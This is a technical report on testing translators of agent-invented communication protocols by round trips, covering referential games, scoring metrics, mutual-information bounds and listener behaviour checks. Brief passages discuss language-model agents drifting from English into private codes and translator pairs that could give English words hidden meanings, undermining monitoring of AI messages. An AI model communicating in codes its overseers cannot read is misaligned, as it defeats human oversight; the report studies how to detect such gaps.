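# Round-trip and back-translation checks for translators of machine-invented messages

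## Machine-invented messages and the idea of translating them there and back

A round-trip check tests a translator when nobody can read one of the two languages. One system translates a message into English, a second system translates the English back, and the tester compares the result with the original. The method has been used on human languages for decades. It has a newer use in artificial intelligence, where programs that learn to cooperate often develop their own signals. People who want to understand these signals need a translation, but they have no dictionary or interpreter to confirm it.

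Current language models also invent their own messages. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) put pairs of language-model agents into an emergency-response game. One agent sees the symptoms of a sick alien, the other holds the treatment instructions, and every character they exchange takes time. When the agents had 150 characters per round and could talk between rounds about earlier ones, those running on the strongest models drifted away from English. A pair of GPT 5.4 agents came to write "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone at all six of the alien's faces for twelve seconds, starting from the left. The game was fully cooperative and gave the agents no reason to hide anything, but shorter messages saved time.

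### Referential games

Much of the research on invented messages uses a simpler setting, the referential game, which descends from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. It has two players, a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees a target, such as a picture, and sends a message made of one or more symbols. The listener sees the message, the target and some other items (the distractors), and has to pick the target. Both players receive a reward of 1 if the listener picks correctly and 0 if not.

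Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, ran the game with photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats and apples. Each round used two photographs, and the speaker sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The symbols meant nothing at the start. The speaker and listener were neural networks that shared no weights, and their only feedback was whether the listener had picked the right photograph. After training, the pairs won 99 to 100% of their test games. The messages that agents develop this way, and how they use them, make up their protocol.

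A toy protocol shows how reward alone can produce one. Suppose there are only four scenes and the speaker has four messages, each a single unit whose letters have no meaning of their own. After training, the agents use the messages as follows.

| Scene | Message | Correct English |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | *ka* | "red circle" |
| red square | *ki* | "red square" |
| blue circle | *mu* | "blue circle" |
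| blue square | *mo* | "blue square" |

Published games can be nearly as simple. *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) used 32 objects, each combining one of eight colours with one of four shapes. Messages were two symbols long, and each round had five candidates.

Freeborn (2025) explains the learning with urns in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, and the model applies directly to the four scenes. The speaker has one urn for each scene, and each urn starts with one ball for each message. The listener has one urn for each message, with one ball for each scene the listener might pick. The speaker draws a ball at random from the urn for the scene, and the listener draws one at random from the urn for the message. When the listener picks the right scene, each player returns the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind.

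The first time the speaker sees a red circle, it sends *ka* with probability 1/4. If the listener picks the red circle, the speaker's red-circle urn now holds two *ka* balls out of five, so the probability of *ka* at the next red circle rises to 2/5. The probability that the listener picks the red circle on receiving *ka* rises by the same amount. Early chance successes therefore develop into regular usage. Neural networks adjust numerical weights instead of adding balls, but they also strengthen whatever earned a reward.

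Nothing in the process ties *ka* to red circles. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair four messages with four scenes, and the agents earn the full reward with any of them. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, states the general result that shuffling the signals of a perfect signalling system produces another perfect one, so the meaning of a signal is "purely conventional". The form of a message is therefore no evidence of its meaning, and a translator can rely only on how the agents use it.

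Reward doesn't guarantee that each state gets its own signal, either. Skyrms also describes partial pooling, in which the speaker sends one signal for several states and the listener responds as best it can. Learning can get stuck there. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) observed something similar in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*. With at most two symbols per message, their agents used 31 distinct messages for 363 concepts, or about eleven concepts per message, and the listener still found the target among five candidates 92% of the time. With up to ten symbols, the number of distinct messages rose to 355 and accuracy to 98.5%. In the earlier photograph game, some speakers used only two symbols in total, which roughly separated living from non-living things.

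A faithful translation expresses in English what the message means in the protocol, which may be much vaguer than the name of the thing the speaker was looking at. If a speaker sends the same message for goats, sheep and cows, "goat" is a mistranslation even in a round where the target is a goat. The toy protocol avoids this problem because each message fits exactly one scene, so the right English is never in doubt.

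### No bilingual speakers and no parallel text

Developers of ordinary translation systems usually train and grade them on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with translations by people who know both languages. For an invented protocol there are no such people, as Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, point out. One might try to build the pairs by putting a person in the agent's position and writing down what the person says. Andreas and colleagues object that two messages from the same situation need not do the same job. Someone who has to tell a red square from a blue circle may well say "the red one", while the toy speaker sends *ki*, which settles the shape as well. A dictionary built on that pair would have *ki* meaning "red". (Their own translator instead matches messages to phrases that would give a listener similar beliefs.)

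Captions are the nearest substitute for reference translations. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) trained a translation model on human image captions paired with messages that a trained speaker produced for the same images. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) trained its translator without any pairs but still needed captions to grade the output. However, a caption describes the picture, and the message may convey only part of it. If a message means something like "some animal", the translation "a giraffe beside a tree" will score well against the caption of a giraffe picture but mislead the reader about the message.

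The resulting dictionary may also work for only one pair of agents. Levy and colleagues trained agents several times, varying the distractors and random starting points, and found no correlation in translation performance between the resulting protocols on identical test images. They conclude that each run develops its own protocol.

Language-model agents are a partial exception because they know English and can be asked what their messages mean. In *GlossoGen*, newcomers to a team sent queries such as "P7?" to get a partner to explain a code. An agent's explanation is a useful lead, but someone still has to check that it matches how the agents actually use the code.

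### One message, there and back

A round trip is attractive because it needs no reference translation. In one round of the toy game, for example, the speaker sees a red square and sends *ki*.

1. The forward translator receives *ki* and writes a text, "red square".
2. The back-translator receives the text and nothing else. It sees neither the scene nor the original message. It produces a message of the protocol, here *ki*, which is the returned message.
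3. The tester compares the returned message with the original. This is the content check, and *ki* against *ki* passes.
4. The tester gives the listener the original message and then the returned one, with the same candidates both times, and compares the two choices. This is the behaviour check. The listener picks the red square twice, so that passes as well.

Let *F* be the forward translator, *B* the back-translator and *m* the original message. The text is *F*(*m*) and the returned message is *B*(*F*(*m*)). The content check tests whether *B*(*F*(*m*)) = *m*. Let *L*(*m*, *C*) be the listener's choice from the candidates *C* on receiving *m*. The behaviour check tests whether *L*(*B*(*F*(*m*)), *C*) = *L*(*m*, *C*).

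If the forward translator renders *ki* only as "a square", the text fits *ki* and *mo* equally well, and the back-translator has to guess. If it guesses *mo*, the content check fails. The behaviour check fails too, because a listener choosing between a red and a blue square picks the blue one. These failures expose a real fault in the forward translation, which left out the colour. If the back-translator guesses *ki*, both checks pass and the fault stays hidden, which is one reason to run many trials and measure the success rate.

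### Starting from a message or starting from a text

The round trip can also start with English. The back-translator turns "red square" into *ki*, the forward translator turns *ki* back into English, and the tester compares the two English texts. Both directions use the same pair of translators but test different things.

A round trip that starts from messages tests whether the English translations preserve the distinctions between messages. If both translators are deterministic and every message returns intact, no two different messages can share a translation, because the back-translator would have to turn the same text into both. The intermediate text in this direction is English, which is what a person who wants to understand the agents will read.

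Starting from texts tests whether English content survives translation into the protocol and back, and the tester only has to compare English with English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tests language models this way, by translating English passages into other languages and back, so the judge never has to read the other language. With an invented protocol, though, this test may fail even when the translators have made no mistake. "A small red square" becomes *ki* and returns as "red square" because the toy protocol cannot express size. A tester who starts only from texts about red things will also never learn how the forward translator handles *mu* and *mo*.

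The two results can disagree. Suppose the agents use a fifth message, *ke*, interchangeably with *ki*, and the forward translator correctly renders both as "red square". The text "red square" comes back unchanged every time. But the back-translator can translate that text into only one of the two messages, so the other fails the content check even though it was translated correctly.

### Testing with back-translation and training with it

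The word "back-translation" has two uses, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. One use is as a test, which goes back at least to the psychologist Richard Brislin. Skorobogat and colleagues credit his 1970 paper with establishing it. Brislin wanted questionnaires that worked across cultures. One bilingual person translated the questions, another translated them back without having seen the original, and the researcher compared the two versions in the source language. This kind of test is used to judge a translation that already exists.

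Back-translation became a standard training method after Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) published *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. To improve a system that translates English into German, they ran 3.6 million sentences of ordinary German text through an existing German-to-English system and added the resulting pairs of machine-made English and genuine German to the training data. The new system scored 2.8 to 3.4 points above their baseline on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human reference translation. This gain is evidence that synthetic pairs are useful for training. The researchers did not translate sentences there and back and compare the results with the originals, so the gain is not evidence that a successful return proves a translation right.

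The two uses overlap when developers train systems to recover the original message. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes systems that are rewarded for how closely the returned English resembles the original. Levy and colleagues' translator for invented protocols also learned partly through back-translation. This report uses "back-translation training" to mean training two translators on each other's output with the goal of recovering the original. A high round-trip score from such a pair mainly shows that the training achieved that goal.

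A pair of translators trained this way is playing something close to a referential game. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) draws this parallel for systems that put a language model's internal activity into English and then reconstruct the activity from the English. The forward translator is the speaker, the back-translator is the listener, and the English text is the message. Reward alone gave *ka* a meaning that only its two users knew, and rewarding translators for successful round trips could in principle give the words "red circle" a private meaning too.

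Testers of human-language translation have a related worry even without joint training. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites a 2005 criticism that a faithful back-translation does not guarantee a faithful translation in between. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), on discrepancies in farm machinery manuals, warns that the back-translation system can recover the source's content and so make a wrong translation look correct. The person reading the English sees only the intermediate translation, which may be wrong even when it passes the check.

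## Comparing the returned message with the original

The best way to get messages for a content check is to let the agents play new rounds and record what the speaker sends. Made-up strings are a poor substitute because agents use only a tiny part of what their channel allows. The agents that Levy and colleagues trained sent six symbols per message from a set of 64, which allows about 69 billion strings. The messages they sent had an entropy of roughly 7 to 9 bits, depending on the type of game, so they were as unpredictable as a choice among about 110 to 620 equally common messages.

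New rounds don't guarantee new messages, either. In the same experiments, only 1 to 7% of test messages had not already occurred in training. A back-translator that had memorised a list of texts and messages could return nearly all the others, so the tester should score the new messages separately. (Levy and colleagues left the trip back into the protocol for future work.)

The tester also has to decide how to score cases in which a translator produces no usable text. *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) describes a round trip from computer code to English and back, and calculates success rates only for cases in which the system produced the English. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *The Communication Bottleneck*. They had one language model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem, and another recover the expression from the word problem alone. A filter rejected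 word problems that contained mathematical notation, and they counted every rejection as a failed trip. Only 20% of the smallest model's word problems passed the filter, so leaving out the rejected ones would have changed its score a great deal.

### Scores for symbols and vectors

Let *m* be the original message, as before, and *m*′ the returned message. The simplest score is the exact-match rate, the share of trials in which *m*′ = *m*. It treats a message with one wrong symbol the same as a completely different message.

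Other scores give partial credit. The Hamming distance between two messages of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one message into the other. Suppose the symbols are digits and 7294 returns as 2947. All four positions differ, so the Hamming distance is 4, but the edit distance is only 2: delete the 7 at the front and add one at the end. Dividing by the length of the longer message makes messages of different lengths comparable:

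similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer message)

Here that gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

BLEU counts shared runs of symbols. Let *p*ₙ be the share of *n*-symbol runs in the returned message that also occur in the original. The usual version uses runs of one to four symbols:

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

*BP* penalizes short output. It equals 1 if the returned message is at least as long as the original, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the original's length and *c* the returned message's. For 2947 the four shares are 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so BLEU is 0. Any wrong four-symbol return of a four-symbol message also scores 0, because its only four-symbol run doesn't match. Agents' messages are often this short, so testers need to use shorter runs or a smoothed version of the score.

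The score chrF works with runs of characters. It averages over run lengths both the precision *P* (the share of the returned message's runs that occur in the original) and the recall *R* (the share of the original's runs that occur in the returned message), and combines them:

chrF = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for translation software, gives the usual settings as runs of up to six characters and β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. If each digit counts as a character and the runs go up to four, 2947 has *P* = *R* = 0.54, so chrF is 0.54. The same returned message gets 0, 0.5 or 0.54 depending on the score, so readers need the name of the score and its settings to interpret a published result.

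Some agents exchange vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. Exact match is useless here because a tiny numerical difference would count as a failure. Testers use the squared error ‖*m* − *m*′‖², the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Its size depends on the scale of the vectors, so they often convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − Σ‖*m* − *m*′‖² / Σ‖*m* − *m̄*‖²

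The sums run over all trials, and *m̄* is the average message. An FVE of 1 means the returned messages match the originals perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than returning the average every time. Researchers who translate language-model activations into text rely mainly on this score.

### How much information the text carries

Consider a forward translator for the toy protocol that reports only colour. It writes "red" for *ka* and *ki*, and "blue" for *mu* and *mo*. If the four messages are equally common, it takes 2 bits to identify one of them, but a choice between two texts carries only 1 bit. A back-translator that receives "red" has to guess between *ka* and *ki*. It returns the right message half the time if it guesses at random. If it always picks *ka*, it is right every time for *ka* and never for *ki*, which again makes half. No back-translator can do better with these texts.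 (Whether the lost shape also affects play depends on the candidates in front of the listener.)

Mutual information makes this argument general. For two variables *X* and *Y* it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

and measures how many bits one variable reveals about the other. Let *M* be the original message, *T* the text and *M*′ the returned message. The back-translator sees only the text, so it cannot add information about the original that the text lacks:

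*I*(*M*; *T*) ≥ *I*(*M*; *M*′)

The data-processing inequality implies that the text carries at least as much information about the original message as the returned message does. With the colour-only translator, both carry 1 bit.

An exact-match rate also gives a minimum, through a result called Fano's inequality. With *K* equally common messages and an error rate *e*,

*I*(*M*; *T*) ≥ log₂ *K* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log₂(*K* − 1)

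where *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). If 90% of the four toy messages return intact, the text carries at least 1.37 bits. Colour alone supplies 1 bit, so the text must contain something more.

The argument holds only if the back-translator receives nothing but the text. If it also saw the scene, for example, it could return the right message from an empty translation. Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high. The tester can gauge the excess by shuffling the returned messages among the trials, which destroys any real connection with the originals, and recalculating the estimate.

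However, the inequality concerns only whether messages can be told apart, which a translator can achieve with the wrong words. If the translator wrote "blue" for *ka* and *ki* and "red" for *mu* and *mo*, every number above would stay the same, but a human reader would misunderstand every message. *VeriTrans* (2026), which describes a system that turns English into logical formulas and back, makes a similar point when it cautions that comparing the original English with the returned English "does not test semantic equivalence" between the English and the formula.

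Some evidence suggests that agreement goes with faithful translation when the translators already know both languages. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had language models translate 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, then into English, then back into logic. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent, and the system tried to repair those that were not. A separate, smaller model then compared each original rule with the English produced from its formula. It judged the two unrelated or contradictory 1.45 to 2.52 times as often for rules that still failed the solver's check as for rules that passed. It also flagged about 16% of the rules that passed, though the smaller model itself makes mistakes. These results are hard to extend to invented protocols. Language models have seen so much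 English and logic that when they make an error, they could usually have produced a correct translation, whereas a translator of an invented protocol starts without that knowledge.

### Synonyms

Exact match is too strict for synonyms such as *ki* and *ke*. If the four scenes are equally common and the speaker sends each synonym for half of the red squares, a translator that correctly writes "red square" for both can reach only 87.5%, because one of them always fails to match. Writing "red square" for one and "a red square" for the other could raise the score to 100% without making the English more accurate.

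In formal languages, software can test for equivalence instead. Suau and colleagues used an algebra program that accepts *B* + *A* as a correct return of *A* + *B*. *What It Wants Me To Say* reports separate rates for identical code and for code with equivalent output.

When the trip starts and ends in English, testers can compare sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network assigns to sentences so that similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure is cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, compare "the phone is broken" with "this iphone is smashed". The similarity is 0 if the vectors only count the main words, but 0.505 with embeddings. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation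 for Quality Estimation*, translated "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" into German and back, and got "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". This good paraphrase scored 14.99 out of 100 on BLEU, but 98.07 on an embedding-based metric.

Embedding networks learn from human text, so there is no ready-made one for an invented protocol. A tester who suspects that *ki* and *ke* are synonyms has to look at how the agents use them, for instance by comparing the scenes in which the speaker sends each.

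### Similar strings with unrelated meanings

Partial credit has the opposite weakness of rewarding similar strings even when their meanings differ. In some of the 24 possible versions of the toy protocol, *ka* means "red circle" and *ki* means "blue square". Returning *ki* for *ka* would then get both colour and shape wrong, yet half the characters would match.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, define two properties that bear on this. Let *X* be the input that the speaker sees, as a vector, and *S*(*X*) the message it sends. A protocol is semantically consistent if

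E[Var(*X* | *S*(*X*) = *m*)] < Var(*X*)

where the average E runs over messages as the speaker uses them. In other words, two inputs that share a message are closer together, on average, than two random inputs. The stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, also covers messages that are merely near each other:

E[‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖² | ‖*S*(*x*₁) − *S*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ ε] < E[‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖²]

This must hold for every ε above zero up to a threshold that is at least the smallest distance between two different messages. Partial credit makes sense only if a protocol has something like this stricter property.

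Referential games don't guarantee even semantic consistency. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that with one distractor and no limits on the listener's abilities, the best speakers minimise Σ *P*(*m*)², the sum of the squared message frequencies. Only the frequencies matter, so the inputs that share a message can be unrelated. In their example, the inputs are the whole numbers from −6 to 6 without zero, and the speaker sends one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. This protocol is optimal, but the average input for every message is 0, so the messages explain none of the variance in the inputs. The messages could be read as "one away from zero", "two away from zero" and so on, but the definition of semantic consistency assumes that similar inputs are close together, as Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge. If the listener instead has to reconstruct the input and the loss is the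 squared distance from the original, every optimal protocol is semantically consistent, provided that the speaker is capable of at least one consistent protocol.

In practice, agents trained on referential games did better than this worst case. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes, with messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They compared each protocol with a baseline that shuffled the pictures between messages but kept the number of pictures per message. The variance among pictures with the same message was 18% below the baseline for referential games and 48% below it for reconstruction. On handwritten digits, the figures were 31% and 64%.

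The evidence for the stricter property is weak. To test it, Ben Zion and colleagues divided the ten symbols into five pairs and made the speaker build each message from a single pair, creating five groups of 16 similar messages. The variance within these groups was only 3 to 9% below a random baseline, whichever game the agents had played. Ben Zion and colleagues suspect that the groups were too large to show the effect. Until there is better evidence, a tester should check the protocol before giving credit for near misses. One way is to calculate its topographic similarity, the correlation between distances among inputs and edit distances among messages. On the coloured shapes, it averaged 0.34 for reconstruction but only 0.09 for referential games, a score too low to justify partial credit.

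### Frequent messages and chance

Suppose the red circle now comes up in 70% of rounds and each of the other scenes in 10%. The colour-only translator still writes "red" or "blue", and the back-translator always answers *ka* to "red" and *mu* to "blue". The exact-match rate rises from 50% to 80%, although the text is no more informative about shape than before.

Three baselines help to interpret such a figure. The random baseline returns a message chosen at random from the protocol. The shuffled baseline pairs each original with the returned message from another trial, which preserves how often each message occurs but removes the link between an original and its own returned message. The most-frequent baseline always returns the most common message.

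| Exact-match rate | Scenes equally common | Red circle in 70% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random message | 25% | 25% |
| Shuffled returns | 25% | 58% |
| Most frequent message | 25% | 70% |
| Colour-only translator | 50% | 80% |

Always answering *ka* would score 70%, so the translator's 80% gains 10 of the remaining 30 points, although that score looks like a great success against the random baseline. With equally common scenes, the translator gains 25 of 75 points, which is also a third. The average over distinct messages, which counts rare ones as much as common ones, is 50% in both cases because *ka* and *mu* always return and *ki* and *mo* never do. A report should include this average along with the overall rate and all three baselines.

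Messages from untrained agents are another useful control. Levy and colleagues translated such messages into English and got a BLEU score of 0.07 against image captions, compared with 6 to 9 for trained agents. In a content check, however, meaningless messages might score very well, because a capable pair of translators could spell out the symbols in the text and read them back. A high score on these messages would indicate that the translators can preserve strings that have no meaning.

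### Which translator made the mistake

Suppose *ki* returns as *mo*. The forward translator may have correctly written "red square" and the back-translator misread it, or the forward translator may have wrongly written "blue square" and the back-translator rendered it correctly. Crone and colleagues point out that the score is the same in either case. Errors can also cancel out. Moon and colleagues describe how the name "Kim Jong Un" was shortened to "Kim" in translation and returned in full.

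One solution is to test the back-translator alone on texts known to be correct. Suau and colleagues did this by replacing the word problems with lossless computer notation. Two mid-sized models recovered 85 to 88% of the expressions from the notation, but only 51 to 70% from word problems written by leading models. So the back-translators caused some of the failures, and the wording of the problems caused many more. With an invented protocol, though, the tester rarely has such texts.

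Suau and colleagues also gave every word problem to 16 different models. They attributed failures to the readers if at least one model recovered the expression, and to the writer if none did. By this rule, at least 73.6% of failures came from the writer, and the share was as high as 91.1% with smaller panels. When most readers agree on the same wrong expression, the text is probably a clear description of the wrong thing, and when they disagree, it is probably garbled or ambiguous. The results also depended heavily on which model wrote and which read. When Gemma-3-27B wrote and Gemini-3.1-Pro read, 4.4% of expressions survived, compared with 64.8% when the roles were reversed.

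The one-success rule would be unreliable for a small protocol. Lucky guesses are rare with arithmetic expressions because they have so many possible forms, but the toy protocol has only four messages. If the forward translator renders *ki* as "red" and 16 back-translators each guess between *ka* and *ki*, at least one will almost certainly return *ki*, and the translation would pass even though it left out the shape. With so few messages, the tester should look at the whole distribution of answers. An even split between *ka* and *ki* shows that the translation doesn't specify the shape.

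Another approach is to ask a language model which step caused the error. Amrollahi and colleagues told a model to check the three translation steps in order and stop at the first error. GPT-5.2 identified the first step as the source of the error in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When the researchers asked it to consider all the steps together, the share fell from 84% to 9% on one set of failed traffic rules and from 96% to 16% on the wildlife rules. The diagnosis evidently depended more on the instructions than on the errors. GPT-5.2 could read both English and logic, but a judge of an invented protocol could not read the original message and would need records of the scenes in which the speaker sends it.

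## Checking whether the listener still acts the same way

The behaviour check compares the original message with the returned one by their effect on the listener. If *ki* comes back as its synonym *ke*, the content check fails, but the listener picks the red square either way, so the behaviour check passes. The tester doesn't have to know beforehand which messages are synonyms. A message that comes back unchanged passes automatically, so the check adds information only about messages that come back changed.

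### Playing the same round twice

The tester plays each round twice and changes only the message:

1. Record what the listener has in front of it, anything it remembers from earlier rounds, and the original message *m*.
2. Freeze the listener's weights, give it *m*, and record its choice, the probability of each possible action, and the reward.
3. Restore the listener's starting state, give it the returned message *m*′, and record the same things.
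4. Repeat this for many rounds and compare the two sets of records.

Some listeners draw their actions at random from their probabilities. If a listener picks the red square 80% of the time and the red circle 20% of the time, two runs on the same message will match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes this noise. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) does this in experiments that alter agents' messages. One of its tests also changes only the receiver's copy of the message. This matters in longer games, where a speaker may react to its own earlier messages.

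The simplest score is the agreement rate, the share of rounds in which the listener makes the same choice both times. The action probabilities are more sensitive. Let *p*(*a* | *m*, *C*) be the probability that the listener takes action *a* on receiving *m* with the candidates *C*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ *p*(*a* | *m*, *C*) ln [*p*(*a* | *m*, *C*) / *p*(*a* | *m*′, *C*)]

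where the sum runs over the actions. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical. If the listener favours the red square over the red circle by 90% to 10% on the original message and by 60% to 40% on the returned one, its most likely choice is unchanged, but the divergence is 0.23. The divergence is infinite if the returned message rules out an action that was possible before. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two and always stays finite.

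Reward shows how much a change in behaviour matters, but it can't replace the agreement rate. A listener that picks one wrong candidate on *m* and a different wrong one on *m*′ earns 0 both times, although its behaviour has changed. If the listener misreads the original message, a good round trip should lead it to make the same mistake.

### The same translations in two games

With the colour-only translator, the back-translator has to guess between the two messages of each colour. Suppose the agents play two games with the toy protocol. In one, the listener puts the speaker's item into a red or blue bin. If *ki* returns as *ka*, the listener still chooses the red bin, so the behaviour check passes every time. In the other, the listener has to pick the right scene from all four. A switch from *ki* to *ka* then changes its choice, so the check passes only half the time.

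The content check gives 50% in both games because it doesn't involve the listener. A perfect behavioural score in the bin game means only that the translations preserve what the listener needs to sort by colour. To test whether the translations also preserve shape, a tester needs rounds in which the listener's correct action depends on shape.

Some rounds are hard to interpret. If the candidates are a red square and a blue circle, a returned *ka* ("red circle") describes neither. The speaker never sends *ka* in that situation, so the listener was never trained to respond to it there, and its choice is weak evidence about the translation.

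### Meaning as belief

Andreas and colleagues distinguish between defining a message's meaning as the action it leads a listener to take, which the behaviour check compares, and defining it as the belief it gives a listener about the speaker's situation. Their translator uses beliefs, and they give an example of how translating for the right action can mislead.

One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, including a hexagon, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape, and the hexagon is large. Only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the "large" lever, so to guarantee the right action, a translator has to render "hexagon" as "few", even though this gives the listener a false belief about the shape. The more accurate word, "many", can lead the listener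 to pull the wrong lever.

To compare beliefs, let *s* be the speaker's situation and *C* the listener's context. The belief that a message induces is the distribution

β(*m*, *C*) = *p*(*s* | *m*, *C*)

It follows from Bayes' rule: a situation becomes more probable the more common it is in that context and the more often the speaker sends *m* in it. The criterion for translating *m* as a phrase *t* is

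*q*(*m*, *t*) = E[KL(β(*m*, *C*) ‖ β(*t*, *C*))]

where the average runs over contexts in which the message and the phrase are both likely. The translator estimates *q* from samples and chooses the phrase with the lowest value. It learns what human phrases convey from records of what people say in each situation.

In the toy protocol with four equally common scenes, a listener who hears *ki* is certain that the scene is the red square. The phrase "red square" gives the listener the same belief, so *q* is 0. "Red" leaves two scenes equally likely, so *q* = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. "Blue square" rules out the true scene, so *q* is infinite.

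### How much reward a difference in belief can cost

Andreas and colleagues prove that replacing a message with a phrase lowers the expected reward only a little if the two give the listener similar beliefs. Their Proposition 1 covers games in which the speaker sends one message and the listener then takes one action. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on what the two players observe and on the action. The listener is rational, meaning that it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. If *q*(*m*, *t*) is at most *D*, then replacing the message with the phrase lowers the expected reward by at most √(2*D*).

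To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose a vague message leaves a 55% chance that the scene is a red square and a 45% chance that it is a red circle, and the translation reverses these figures. The listener gets a reward of 1 for picking the right scene.

1. The divergence between the two beliefs is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.55) = 0.020, so *D* = 0.020.
2. Let δ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event. Pinsker's inequality states that the divergence is at least 2δ². Here δ is 0.10.
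3. If there are several contexts, Jensen's inequality extends this to averages: the average δ is at most √(*D*/2).
4. A switch from one belief to the other changes the expected reward of any fixed action by at most δ. Under the message's belief, the best action is to pick the red square, which is worth 0.55. Under the translation's belief, it is worth 0.45.
5. A rational listener with the translation takes an action that is at least as good under the translation's belief. It picks the red circle, worth 0.55 under that belief.
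6. The message's belief gives the true odds, and switching back to it costs at most another δ. The red circle is really worth 0.45.

The two switches together cause a loss of at most 2δ, which on average is no more than 2√(*D*/2) = √(2*D*). In this case the limit is 0.20 and the actual loss is 0.10.

The proposition doesn't guarantee that the listener acts the same way. In the example, the listener's choice changes every time, so the agreement rate is 0%, but the reward falls by only 0.10. The bound is also uninformative for large differences in belief, because a loss can't exceed 1 and √(2*D*) reaches 1 at *D* = 0.5. For the translation of *ki* as "red", the bound is 1.18. The actual loss is 0.5 if the listener has to pick from all four scenes and 0 if it only sorts by colour.

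The published proof also has a gap. The criterion *q* gives more weight to contexts where both the message and the phrase are likely, while the proof averages the reward over contexts in general. The bound holds if both averages use the same weights, as they do when the listener has the same candidates in every round.

To apply the result to a round trip, replace the phrase *t* with the returned message *m*′. The limits on the reward and the two switches between beliefs carry over unchanged. The calculation even becomes simpler, because both beliefs now come from the same speaker's habits and the tester needs no model of human language. Two other assumptions are less secure:

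- The listener has to respond rationally to *m*′ as well as to *m*. A trained listener may respond badly to messages that it rarely received in training.
- The speaker has to use *m*′ in the same context at least occasionally, or there is no belief to calculate. If *m*′ rules out a situation that *m* leaves open, *q* is infinite and the bound is useless. This happens whenever *ki* returns as *ka*, even in the bin game, where the switch has no effect on behaviour.

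Used this way, the bound compares two protocol messages, so it does not limit how badly the English text between them might mislead a reader.

### Tests that go only one way

Andreas and colleagues tested beliefs and behaviour separately. In the belief test, the listener received a translated message and two possible situations, and guessed which one the speaker had been in. For translations into English, the listener was a model of human judgement that agreed with real people 77 to 83% of the time, depending on the game.

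The behaviour test used only a driving game, in which two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. Pairs of people had played nearly 400 games and exchanged more than 2,000 messages. The test replayed one person's moves and messages from one of these games, translated the messages into the protocol, and let a trained agent drive the other car. The results appear below beside those of the belief test on the same game. The "most likely phrase" method picks the translation that occurs most often in the same situations.

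| Translation method | Correct guesses, English to protocol | Correct guesses, protocol to English | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 1.35 | 64% |
| Most likely phrase | 45% | 45% | 1.49 | 67% |
| Matching beliefs | 61% | 57% | 1.54 | 67% |

For comparison, two agents sharing the protocol guessed correctly 85% of the time, earned 1.93 and completed 71% of their games. Matching beliefs gave the best translations, but they still lost much of the information. Even random translations reached a 64% completion rate, so a tester who looked only at completed games could barely tell a good translator from a useless one.

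In these one-way tests, each message goes through one translator, and a listener acts on the result or guesses from it. The guesses from English texts therefore directly measure what a reader could learn from the translation, unlike a comparison of *m* with *m*′.

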